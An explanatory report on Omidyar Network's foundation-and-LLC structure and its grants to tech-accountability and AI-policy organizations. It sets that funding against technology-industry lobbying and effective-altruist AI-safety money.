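# Omidyar Network's grants to tech-accountability and AI-policy organizations

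## How Omidyar Network is built and how it came to fund AI policy

Omidyar Network is an American philanthropic investment firm that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004 and still fund. For most of its history it backed a wide range of causes, including microfinance, property rights and education. Since 2024 it has concentrated on the role of digital technology in society. It now funds AI policy work and many tech-accountability groups, meaning nonprofits that investigate or criticize technology companies or campaign to regulate them. Supporters regard this money as a counterweight to the industry's lobbying, while critics regard it as a billionaire's influence on policy and the press, much of it hard to see. Both arguments depend on how much money there is and how much of it outsiders can trace, and the firm's legal structure largely determines how much they can trace.

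Omidyar began in 1998 with an ordinary private foundation, a type of US charity usually funded by one donor. When he launched the new firm, he added a company alongside the foundation. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Founder of eBay Announces New Approach to His Giving*, one of his executives said the appeal was that spending was no longer limited by the foundation's assets, and that "we now have a $10-billion checkbook."

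### The other Omidyar organizations

Omidyar Network belongs to The Omidyar Group, a set of organizations that the couple founded. Several of them began inside Omidyar Network and then left it. Democracy Fund started as an initiative of the firm in 2011 and became an independent foundation in 2014. Luminate, which funds work on digital rights, civic participation and independent media, split off in 2018. Flourish took over the work on financial inclusion in 2019, and Imaginable Futures took over education in 2020. Readers most easily confuse Luminate and Democracy Fund with Omidyar Network because all three have given money in and around politics, media or technology, but each makes grants from its own budget.

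The separation is not complete, though. Pat Christen and Jeff Alvord, the managing directors of The Omidyar Group, sit on Omidyar Network's board. In March 2023, Omidyar Network also approved $7.5 million for Reset, a project of Luminate. This is by far the largest award on Omidyar Network's published list of current awards. Adding Omidyar Network's awards to Luminate's spending could count that sum twice.

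### The foundation and the LLC

Omidyar Network consists of a private foundation and a limited liability company (LLC). Omidyar Network's *How We Invest* calls the pair a "dual checkbook". The foundation, Omidyar Network Fund, Inc., is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. It makes grants to nonprofits for research, meetings, journalism and general running costs. The LLC buys stakes in startups and can also give to 501(c)(4) organizations, the tax category for advocacy groups, which may lobby without limit. The firm says this structure lets it support policy advocacy and ballot initiatives, among other things.

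The division follows from tax law. Section 4945 of the US tax code puts a penalty tax on money that a private foundation spends on lobbying, and on grants that it earmarks for someone else's lobbying. A foundation may still fund public charities, which draw on many donors and may do a limited amount of lobbying. Under Treasury regulations, it can give them general operating support, which they can spend on any of their work, without paying the tax as long as there is no agreement, written or oral, that the money will go to lobbying. If a grant is for a particular project that includes some lobbying, the foundation can safely pay up to the amount budgeted for the project's other work.

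A foundation can truthfully report that it did no lobbying while its grantees press for a bill. On its 2024 *Form 990-PF*, the annual return on which a private foundation lists every grant it paid, Omidyar Network Fund answered "no" when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation. The same return lists dozens of grants for general operating support, several of them to organizations that work on technology policy. This is not a sign of a breach, but a grant's stated purpose on the return reveals little about whether the money helped pay for lobbying.

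A foundation may also give to an organization that is not a public charity if it takes on expenditure responsibility. It must then obtain reports from the recipient and tell the tax authorities how the recipient spent the money. Omidyar Network Fund did this in 2024 for a $250,000 grant to the Associated Press for reporting on generative AI. In principle, it could fund an advocacy group's charitable work in the same way, though it would have to report the grant on its tax return.

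The LLC faces few of these constraints. It can lobby in its own name, fund groups that lobby, and invest for profit, but Omidyar gets no charitable deduction merely for putting money into it. The LLC does not have to publish its grants, and 501(c)(4) groups that receive them must file annual returns but need not name their donors publicly. Outsiders therefore know about the LLC's giving mostly from what the firm or its grantees choose to announce.

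Even the foundation's disclosures come late. An officer signed the 2024 return on November 17, 2025, so a grant paid in January 2024 could have stayed off the public tax record for more than 22 months.

The foundation and the LLC share a staff. The foundation reported no salaries for 2024, and a subsidiary of the LLC supplied its staff. The foundation's tax return lists Mike Kubzansky, then chief executive, as working 21 hours a week for the foundation, which did not pay him. According to Omidyar Network's *Who We Are*, program and policy staff lead most funding decisions, and an investment committee that includes board members may review an award, depending on its size and type. Omidyar Network does not accept unsolicited proposals. Its average award in 2023 and 2024 was $205,000. It says that grantees keep full control over their priorities and public statements.

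### The Demand Progress Action award

Omidyar Network lists a $200,000 award, approved on February 23, 2024, to Demand Progress Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns on technology policy among other issues. An earlier award of $100,000 dates from August 2023. The list gives the recipient, amount, region and date of each award, but not which half of the firm pays for it.

The foundation's 2024 return doesn't list Demand Progress Action among the $38.1 million of grants paid that year or the $2.9 million approved for later payment. Elsewhere on the form, Omidyar Network Fund answered "no" when asked whether it had transferred cash to any political organization, or to any 501(c) organization other than a 501(c)(3) charity. Other awards match the return well, so the omission does not look like a quirk of record-keeping. In December 2023, for example, the firm approved $250,000 each for the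 Associated Press, the AI research group EleutherAI and the AFL-CIO's Working for America Institute, and all three amounts appear on the 2024 return, EleutherAI's in two halves.

The LLC most likely paid the grant. Neither the list nor the return identifies the payer, but this inference fits the firm's own account of what the LLC is for. The firm may instead have delayed the payment or attached conditions that the group had not yet met. At the end of 2024, the foundation had $3.2 million of conditional grant commitments, which it does not record as expenses until the recipients meet the conditions. If the foundation did pay later, the grant should appear on a later return.

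The tax returns alone therefore give only a minimum for the firm's total giving. They are most likely to omit grants to groups that can lobby freely, which are of most interest in a dispute about political influence. The firm's own list can fill some of the gap, but adding the two totals together would count many grants twice. The dates also differ, because the list records when the firm approved an award and the return records when the foundation paid it. The safe method is to match the two sources recipient by recipient, but this can fail when the money passes through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives grants on behalf of a project. For example, AI Now, a research institute critical of the large AI companies, appears on the 2024 return under the name of its sponsor, Aspiration.

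### How much money there is

The figures below come from Omidyar Network Fund's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 and 2024, which give totals but no list of grantees.

| Foundation only, in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net assets at year end | 378.1 | 410.9 |
| Net investment return | 29.1 | 56.6 |
| Grants awarded | 37.7 | 23.5 |
| Staff time and other services from related companies | 14.6 | 12.1 |

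"Grants awarded" counts an unconditional grant when the agreement takes effect, regardless of when the money is paid, so the 2024 figure differs slightly from the $38.1 million on the tax return. The foundation recorded no new cash gifts from the Omidyars in either year. Its original money came from the Pierre M. Omidyar Trust. It is now funded by its investments, and the LLC and other related companies pay for its staff.

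The foundation's grants fell by more than a third in 2025 while its assets grew, so a shortage of money was not the cause. In 2024, Omidyar Network Fund distributed about twice its legal minimum of $18.4 million. US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year. The firm was closing older programs at the time of the drop, which may explain much of it. The LLC may also have taken on a larger share of the giving. Because the LLC publishes no accounts, the fall in the foundation's grants does not establish that the firm as a whole gave less.

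These totals also cover more than AI. The 2024 grants include large sums for labor organizing, civic projects and economic research, along with small gifts to charities that employees chose.

The figure Omidyar Network cites most often is its lifetime funding total. Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying* put it in 2025 at $1.94 billion since 2004, including $1.12 billion in grants to nonprofits and $739 million in investments in for-profit companies. Those two amounts add up to about $1.86 billion, and the firm does not explain the remainder. Omidyar Network still displayed the same numbers in August 2026, each with a plus sign. The foundation alone awarded $23.5 million in 2025, so the published total is probably out of date and too low. The total also covers more than two decades, most of which the firm spent on other causes, so it is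 a poor guide to what the firm now spends on technology.

### The turn to technology

The firm funded AI policy well before ChatGPT's release. In January 2017 it committed $10 million to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, a $27 million fund that pooled several donors' money and made grants through a shared body. The other backers included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Knight Foundation. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center were its academic anchors.

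At that point AI was a side interest. The firm's general outlook changed in 2018, when Kubzansky took charge and began its first strategic review in ten years. David Callahan's *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019) traces the review to the political upheavals of the period. The firm's leaders blamed these upheavals partly on capitalism's failure to spread prosperity, and also saw people using technology to amplify grievances and spread disinformation. This was a considerable shift for a firm that an internet entrepreneur had founded on the belief that markets do good. The resulting strategy came to have three strands: responsible technology, a reform of capitalism, and "belonging", the firm's word for work on social division.

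In July 2024 Omidyar Network announced a new mission, to steer the digital revolution toward "shared power, prosperity, and possibility". Its *Unpacking our new mission* (2024) confirmed in October that a single focus on technology's role in society would replace the three strands. The firm designed the strategy to last five years, according to its *Three Important Lessons We're Applying to Our New Tech-Focused Strategy* (2024). It was also leaving India, where it had invested in startups since 2010, and now concentrates on the United States while monitoring European rules.

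Omidyar Network now describes a policy program with four parts: antitrust enforcement and other measures against concentration in the technology industry; online safety, especially for children; publicly owned computing and data for AI; and legal protection for workers whose employers monitor or manage them with software. The program does not include catastrophic risk from advanced AI, the main concern of many other AI-policy funders. The firm has also turned toward state legislatures, above all California's, where it funds groups and endorses bills.

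Michele Jawando took over this program in 2026. Omidyar Network (2026) named her Kubzansky's successor on March 11, and Kubzansky left to build a new organization for AI investment in the public interest. Jawando is a civil rights lawyer who had worked for members of Congress, at the Center for American Progress (a liberal think tank), and as an executive at Google. She joined the firm in 2021 and became president in 2025.

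Jawando had helped design the 2024 strategy and did not announce a new one when she was appointed. The Associated Press, which discloses that it receives Omidyar Network money for its AI coverage, reported that she planned to do more of the same work: influencing state legislatures, consulting underrepresented communities and drawing other foundations into AI. By then she also co-chaired a coalition of foundations that was committing $500 million to AI that serves the public's interests.

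## Who received the money, and how much

### The $30 million commitment

Omidyar Network made its best-known AI pledge in its own name, two years before it joined that coalition. In December 2023, it promised an initial $30 million for work on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT (Omidyar Network, 2023). Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that the firm wanted to put AI's immediate risks ahead of threats to humanity's survival.

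One of the pledge's three aims was to bring a wider range of people into decisions about AI. Humane Intelligence, which organizes public exercises to find flaws in AI models, would expand its auditing work. The Collective Intelligence Project would hold "alignment assemblies" to give more people a say in how AI is governed.

The firm also wanted more competition and less concentrated power in the AI industry. AI Now would do policy research on this. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group, would work with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator on proposals for publicly owned alternatives to commercial AI.

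The last aim was for workers to share in the gains from AI and influence how employers use it. The partner named for this aim was the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the largest US federation of unions and planned to help workers tell their stories to Congress and state legislatures.

Omidyar Network has not published a full account of how it spent the $30 million. The announcement gave no amounts for individual partners, but the firm's other records supply some:

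- Economic Security Project Action: $400,000
- AFL-CIO Technology Institute: $250,000
- Collective Intelligence Project: $223,000
- Humane Intelligence: $200,000
- AI Now: $150,000

These grants add up to about $1.2 million, or 4 percent of the pledge. Adding every other grant on the foundation's 2024 tax return that mentions AI brings the total to about $4.5 million, or 15 percent. Both comparisons with the pledge are rough, because neither the return nor the firm's award list shows which grants counted toward it.

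The firm may have kept its promise despite the gap, because part of the $30 million was never going to be grants. The announcement said that the firm would also put money into private venture capital funds, which would back companies using generative AI for medical diagnosis, chip design, electric-vehicle batteries and business analytics. The LLC, which publishes no accounts, probably made those investments. Other grants may date from 2025 or later. In March 2026, Fine Day Radio's *Civil Rights Attorney Takes Helm of eBay Founder's AI Philanthropy Group* described a $30 million generative-AI portfolio that the firm had assembled over recent years, which suggests that it committed the full sum.

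Omidyar Network says it also led a group of philanthropies that bought a stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, in 2024. ImpactAlpha's *Omidyar Network, Kapor Capital and SF Foundation commit $25 million* mentions what is probably the same deal, in which the firm and the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations invested a combined $7.5 million early that year. The firm has not said how much of the $7.5 million was its own money or whether it counted toward the $30 million.

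### The main grantees

The table draws on two records. "Return" means a 2024 payment reported on Omidyar Network's tax return, the *Return of Private Foundation*. "List" means an award on Omidyar Network's published list, with the date of approval.

| Kind | Grantee | What it does | Amount | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antitrust | American Economic Liberties Project | Campaigns for tougher antitrust enforcement | $350,000 | 2024 | Return |
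| Antitrust | Open Markets Institute | Researches monopoly power and argues for breaking it up | $300,000 | 2024 | Return |
| AI research and critique | Partnership on AI | Brings companies, academics and nonprofits together on AI practices | $405,859 | 2024 | Return |
| AI research and critique | Distributed AI Research Institute | Studies AI's harms with the communities affected | $300,000 | 2024 | Return |
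| AI research and critique | Data & Society | Researches the social effects of data and automation | $300,000 | 2024 | Return |
| AI research and critique | Collective Intelligence Project | Runs public deliberation on AI | $223,000 | 2024 | Return |
| AI research and critique | Humane Intelligence | Tests AI models with public participation | $200,000 | October 2023 | List |
| AI research and critique | AI Now | Researches the power of large AI companies | $150,000 | 2024 | Return |
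| Campaigning | 5Rights Foundation | Promotes children's rights and safety online | $550,000 | May 2023 | List |
| Campaigning | Economic Security Project Action | Advocates public options and limits on corporate power | $400,000 | November 2023 | List |
| Campaigning | Accountable Tech | Campaigns against harmful practices by large platforms | $350,000 (two awards) | September and October 2023 | List |
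| Campaigning | Tech Oversight Project | Campaigns for laws to rein in large technology companies | $150,000 | December 2023 | List |
| Labor | AFL-CIO Technology Institute | Represents workers' interests in technology policy | $250,000 | 2024 | Return |
| Open models | EleutherAI | Builds and studies openly available AI models | $250,000 (two payments) | 2024 | Return |
| Online harms | Reset, a Luminate project | Works on digital threats to democracy | $7,500,000 | March 2023 | List |
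| Conservative economics | American Compass | Develops pro-worker economic policy for the right | $325,000 (three payments) | 2024 | Return |

The amounts are not lifetime totals, since the firm's list includes earlier awards to several of the same groups, such as $250,000 to American Economic Liberties Project and $200,000 to Open Markets, both in 2023. The AFL-CIO and EleutherAI grants appear in both records, but the table includes each only once.

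Reset received $7.5 million, more than all the other grantees in the table combined and about two-fifths of the roughly $18 million in listed awards that the firm approved in 2023. Most of the other groups received between $150,000 and $400,000, which could pay for a few staff members but would not sustain a large national campaign.

The 2024 return lists the antitrust groups but none of the four campaigning groups, either because the foundation had already paid them in 2023 or because the LLC paid them. Omidyar Network says it funds antitrust work because monopolies can obstruct rivals, limit consumers' choices and stop innovating. It also helps smaller technology companies explain to policymakers how larger competitors' conduct affects them.

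Omidyar Network has a progressive reputation, but it has funded American Compass, a conservative think tank run by Oren Cass that argues Republicans should do more for workers. NOTUS's *Why Foundations That Back Progressives Are Funding a Leading Conservative Think Tank* reported that Omidyar Network and the Hewlett Foundation had supplied a substantial amount of the think tank's funding. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks nonprofits, Omidyar Network's website in April 2024 listed $500,000 for American Compass under its program to reform capitalism. The grants therefore came from the firm's economic work, and AI was not their stated purpose.

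Pinpoint Policy Institute (2026), a critic of American Compass, calculated that liberal foundations gave the think tank at least $1.7 million in 2024, about 65 percent of its contributions. That implies total contributions of about $2.6 million, of which Omidyar Network Fund's $325,000 would be about an eighth.

### How much of the giving concerns AI

The 2024 return is the latest public record that lists all of the foundation's grants, so it is the best basis for estimating AI's share. The strictest workable rule counts a grant only if the recipient's name or the grant's stated purpose mentions AI. Twenty-two entries, covering 19 recipients, meet this rule. They total $3,401,788, or 8.9 percent of the $38,062,347 the foundation paid.

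The share grows as the definition widens. Each row below includes the rows above it.

| Grants counted | Total, in millions of dollars | Share of 2024 grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient or purpose names AI | 3.40 | 8.9% |
| Plus American Economic Liberties Project and Open Markets' general support | 3.90 | 10.3% |
| Plus the AFL-CIO Technology Institute | 4.15 | 10.9% |
| Plus all other grants that name workers, labor, unions, jobs or employment | 8.09 | 21.3% |

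The first antitrust step adds little because half of Open Markets' money was for research and education on AI and was already counted. Including labor groups raises the total much more. The largest labor grant was $1.1 million for the California Coalition for Worker Power, and the grant's stated purpose has nothing to do with technology. Counting groups that organize workers but do not say so in their names, such as the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, would bring the total close to a quarter. That would be a fair measure of the foundation's support for workers but would greatly overstate its spending on AI.

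The strict rule, on the other hand, misses general operating support for Data & Society and the Collective Intelligence Project, and $275,000 to the Rochester Institute of Technology for tools to identify deepfakes. Including these three recipients raises the share from 8.9 to 11 percent. Adding the two antitrust groups and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute brings it to 13 percent. A reasonable estimate for 2024 is therefore about a tenth of the foundation's grants, or a little more.

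Much of this money paid for research and education. The Social Science Research Council received $250,000 for research on AI, and Carnegie Mellon University received the same amount for its Open Forum for AI. New York University got $99,964 for work on the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to computing power and data. Stanford's Rock Center got $86,957 to record teaching modules on AI's opportunities, risks and oversight. The Trust for Civic Infrastructure, a project unrelated to AI, received $3 million, almost as much as all 22 AI entries together.

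The return also lists grants that the foundation had approved but not yet paid, including another $200,000 for AI Now. In this part of the form, the names don't match the addresses and purposes. AI Now's grant is listed under the name of the Amalgamated Charitable Foundation, with the address of Aspiration, AI Now's sponsor, so anyone who searches the form by recipient name would attribute the grant to the wrong organization.

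AI grants' share of the total may have changed considerably since 2024. Grant spending was higher that year than in 2022, when the foundation paid $30.4 million, according to Omidyar Network's *Return of Private Foundation* (2025) for that tax year, or in 2025, when Omidyar Network Fund awarded $23.5 million. If AI grants had stayed at $3.4 million while older programs closed, their share would have risen to about 14 percent in 2025, and the new focus on technology could have pushed it higher. But the foundation's 2025 tax return, which would name the recipients, does not yet appear to be public, and the newest award on the firm's list dates from March 2024.

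All of these percentages describe the foundation alone. If the LLC made large AI grants or investments, the firm's overall share could be higher.

### Money pledged with other funders

Several larger figures associated with Omidyar Network are joint totals, and the firm has not published its share of any of them. The $30 million pledge has also been counted in a larger total. Omidyar Network said at the time that the pledge was part of a funders' initiative that the White House had launched the month before, whose members were together putting hundreds of millions of dollars into generative AI.

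In May 2024 Omidyar Network joined the Kapor Foundation and the San Francisco Foundation in pledging $25 million for California, to support organizations working to make AI more equitable. San Francisco Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25 Million to Center Equity in AI* (2024) presented the pledge as a response to Governor Gavin Newsom's 2023 executive order on generative AI. The 2024 tax return of Omidyar Network's foundation is little help in tracing the money, because the only AI grant it lists that names California is $110,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for a survey on AI in the state. Omidyar Network may have counted the same grants toward both the $25 million and its earlier $30 million.

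The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund is much smaller. Emma Leiken, who worked on Omidyar Network's responsible technology team, co-founded it, and several funders contribute. Susan Crown Exchange's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* lists the 26 groups in the fund's first round, which received an average of about $77,000. They included Encode Justice, a youth coalition on AI policy, and Design It For Us, which campaigns for online safety laws. Omidyar Network also made direct grants to two others, 5Rights and Public Knowledge, so its money could reach them by both routes.

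### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is the $500 million coalition that Jawando co-chaired when she became chief executive. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) announced it in October 2025 as a five-year initiative of ten foundations, co-chaired by Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation. The other members are the Ford, Mellon, Mozilla, Kapor, Lumina, Doris Duke and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. They chose to work on labor and the economy, the humanities, security, democracy, and education.

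The $500 million includes a pooled fund and aligned grantmaking. Members contribute to the pooled fund, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors, makes grants from it. In aligned grantmaking, each foundation chooses and pays for grants from its own budget and counts them toward the shared commitment. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* says these grants will come from across the members' own portfolios. The founders promised "new investments", but their launch announcement set no baseline for deciding which grants are new, so a foundation could count a grant it would have made anyway.

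The founders have not said how they divide the $500 million between the two kinds of spending or among themselves. An equal split would be $50 million each, or $10 million a year, and that annual amount is more than 40% of what Omidyar Network's foundation awarded in 2025. An equal split seems unlikely because the Ford Foundation's $16 billion endowment is almost 40 times the net assets of Omidyar Network's foundation. Adding the whole $500 million to Omidyar Network's own giving would greatly overstate it, and adding even Omidyar Network's aligned grants would count them twice.

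The first grants from the pooled fund came in May 2026, under the headline figure of "more than $18 million". Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* breaks this down:

- $5 million went to ten organizations, at $500,000 each. They included AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Partnership on AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology, TechEquity and the Pulitzer Center.
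- $3 million was for AI Civics, a program led by Data & Society that will hold community discussions about AI in public libraries.
- $10 million was for a future open call, so it had no recipients yet.

Only $8 million of the $18 million had a named recipient. That amount is 1.6 percent of the five-year commitment. Omidyar Network's foundation had paid AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Partnership on AI, Kinfolk Tech and Data & Society in 2024. Those five groups received $5 million of the $8 million or led the work it funded. The pooled fund gave them access to other foundations' money, in larger amounts than Omidyar Network's foundation had paid them in 2024.

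The open call followed on September 10, 2026. Humanity AI (2026) invited US nonprofits to propose projects in education, labor, and the arts and humanities, leaving out security and democracy, the other two areas the founders had chosen. It required that the people most affected by the technology lead the work. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. Eligible projects include campaigns for rules on how employers and schools use AI, but not projects that mainly do research, teach people to use AI tools or promote their adoption. With grants of that size, the $10 million could support as few as ten projects or more than a hundred. Applications closed on October 21, and Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any awards by early December.

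## The case that the money is a needed counterweight

Omidyar Network's staff and grantees argue that technology companies dominate the writing of rules for their own products, and that groups with other interests can't afford to keep up. Anamitra Deb, the firm's senior vice president of programs and policy, told Pluribus News in 2025 that the largest companies were "tilting the playing field away from the public interest". Deb acknowledged that a billionaire backs the firm, but called its money "tiny drops in the bucket" compared with what the industry can spend.

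Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said that funders like Omidyar Network give independent nonprofits "a fighting chance". Every grantee that Pluribus News reached called the support vital. Grantees are unlikely to tell a reporter otherwise, but Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said more specifically that the firm brings advocates together and then lets them lead.

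Jawando focuses more on who gets to make decisions about AI. She told the Associated Press that responsible AI "shouldn't be just one company's mantra" and that the country lacks a public framework for governing AI. In the same article, Kubzansky conceded that technology companies will always outspend philanthropy. Both claim that a much smaller sum can still keep other people involved in the debate. Evidence that companies spend more supports only part of this case, which also depends on the grants changing what happens.

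### Company money

The lobbying gap is real, but its size depends heavily on which companies one counts. Eleven technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). At that rate, they would need less than four months to spend what Omidyar Network's foundation awarded in all of 2025. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter.

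OpenAI and Anthropic still spend less on federal lobbying than Google and Microsoft. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, put their spending in the first half of 2026 at $2.22 million for OpenAI and $3.53 million for Anthropic, against roughly $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft. OpenAI's figure had nearly doubled and Anthropic's had nearly tripled, while Google's and Microsoft's had barely changed.

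The table below compares company money with the foundation's grants in the same years. The 2022 lobbying figure comes from Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023). The figure for 2024 and 2025 derives from the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That report put the three companies' total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. The last row uses the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

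| Period | Company or company-linked money | Millions of dollars | Omidyar Network's foundation, grants for all purposes, in millions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | almost 69 | 30.4 |
| 2024 and 2025 | Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | about 18 | 61.2 |
| 2025 | First round of the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund | 50 | 23.5 |

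Only about a tenth of the foundation's 2024 grants concerned AI. Three of the leading AI companies together spent two to three times that amount on federal lobbying, an average of about $9 million a year. The middle row seems to weaken Deb's argument because it counts all of the foundation's grants, which came to more than three times the companies' lobbying. The totals are also not directly comparable, because lobbying disclosures cover contact with officials and the preparation for it but leave out most advertising and donations, and the grants pay for much besides advocacy.

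Omidyar Network has also lobbied Congress directly. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Omidyar Network Services LLC* lists the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Open App Markets Act among the bills that the firm's lobbyists worked on. Both would have restricted how the largest platforms treat smaller rivals, and neither became law. One would expect that result if the platform companies dominate, but many bills fail in Congress without opposition from Meta or Google.

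Comparing one funder with a whole industry exaggerates the imbalance. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry coalition Chamber of Progress, told Pluribus News that technology companies face organized labor and the industries they disrupt as well as foundation-funded groups. Humanity AI's $500 million averages $100 million a year, which is more than four times Issue One's quarterly lobbying figure, although much of the money will go to education, the arts and other work with little connection to legislation. The lobbying figures are also all federal, so they don't measure the balance of forces in California, where Omidyar Network does most of its legislative work.

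The industry's advantage is clearest in elections, where a private foundation can't legally back candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns) put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on a single candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York, nearly as much as Omidyar Network's foundation awarded to all its grantees in 2025. Bores, who lost the primary, had written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI that Omidyar Network endorsed.

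Only part of the $50.7 million is money against regulation. Leading the Future, the larger network, gets money from OpenAI's president and investors. Its rival, Public First, favors tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive. The two fought over Bores, and the $21.3 million includes spending both for and against him. Public First's accounts show that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

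The super PACs also got less for their money than the totals suggest. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that by October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed went on to lose. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which Omidyar Network has funded, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and automation.

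Voters may therefore restrain the industry in elections more than any grantmaker could. But few voters follow the amendments to a data-privacy bill, and someone has to pay the people who do, so the counterweight argument is stronger for the details of legislation.

Company-linked philanthropy is larger still, but most of it does not compete directly with Omidyar Network's grants. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The recipients provide legal aid and other local services, run arts organizations or publish community news. They may use any company's AI products or none, and the fund does not pay for policy campaigns. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, valued those shares at $48 billion, about 25 times what Omidyar Network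 says it has committed since 2004. The pledge's eventual value depends on the price the shares sell for, but even a small part of it would exceed the Omidyar money.

### Effective altruist money

Supporters also see the firm as a counterweight to donors from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. These donors fund much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money.

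Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) made the complaint about this funding widely known. Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led AI legislation alongside the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

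Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction risk would push bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy off the agenda. She also thought that requiring a government license to build advanced AI, one favored remedy, would protect the few companies able to obtain one. Civil rights and consumer groups, including Public Citizen, had begun to organize in response, but Raji said they were badly outmatched.

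The sums in Politico's report support that, at least for 2023. That spring Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million for biosecurity. The $15.5 million total was close to the roughly $18 million in awards that Omidyar Network listed for all purposes that year. The AI grant alone was larger than the $3.4 million that Omidyar Network's foundation spent in 2024 on grants that name AI. Open Philanthropy had also given Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. These figures are several years old, and Coefficient Giving's current AI budget may be quite different.

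Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, rejected most of the criticism. He said the organization took no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, that many of its AI policy grantees do not share its worries about catastrophe, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than small ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document slightly weakens this defense. In it, the organization wrote that the program would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

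Zwetsloot also argued that Congress needs technical staff partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it, which is very close to Deb's case for Omidyar Network. The firm helped launch a program similar to the fellowships, an academy that teaches California's legislative staff about AI. The conflict of interest that ethics experts saw in the fellowships is weaker there, because the academy trains people the state already employs, whereas Horizon paid its fellows' salaries.

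Omidyar Network did set out to shift attention from existential risk to immediate harms. Before announcing its $30 million, it commissioned focus groups from FGS Global, a communications consultancy, to help decide what to fund. Participants wanted to put immediate harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and the misuse of intellectual property ahead of existential risk, Axios reported, and Omidyar Network set its priorities accordingly. The focus groups are weak evidence that the public shares those priorities, because such groups are too small to measure public opinion and Axios did not say who took part or what the moderators asked.

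Omidyar Network Fund made one grant that mentions effective altruism (EA) by name, $120,000 in 2024 for an Aspen Institute project called "Beyond EA". The title suggests an effort to develop alternatives to EA, but it is weak evidence of what Aspen did with the money. The grant was about 0.3 percent of the foundation's grants that year, so opposing EA was at most a small part of its budget.

The two camps have also worked together more than their rivalry suggests. In April 2023 a RAND researcher emailed a draft licensing plan to several people at Omidyar Network, Politico found. The clearest case is SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits the campaign to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and to three groups. They are Economic Security California Action itself, which Omidyar Network funds, and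 two groups that focus on risks from advanced systems, Encode and an AI safety group. Economic Security California Action and Encode had earlier worked with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety on SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million.

SB 53 suited everyone because it combined two agendas. It requires developers of the largest models to take safety measures meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and it establishes CalCompute, a public computing service. Omidyar Network (2025) listed the law among its successes, describing CalCompute and the whistleblower protections but not mentioning catastrophic risk. In a separate statement, it welcomed the safety rules and praised Encode alongside its own grantees.

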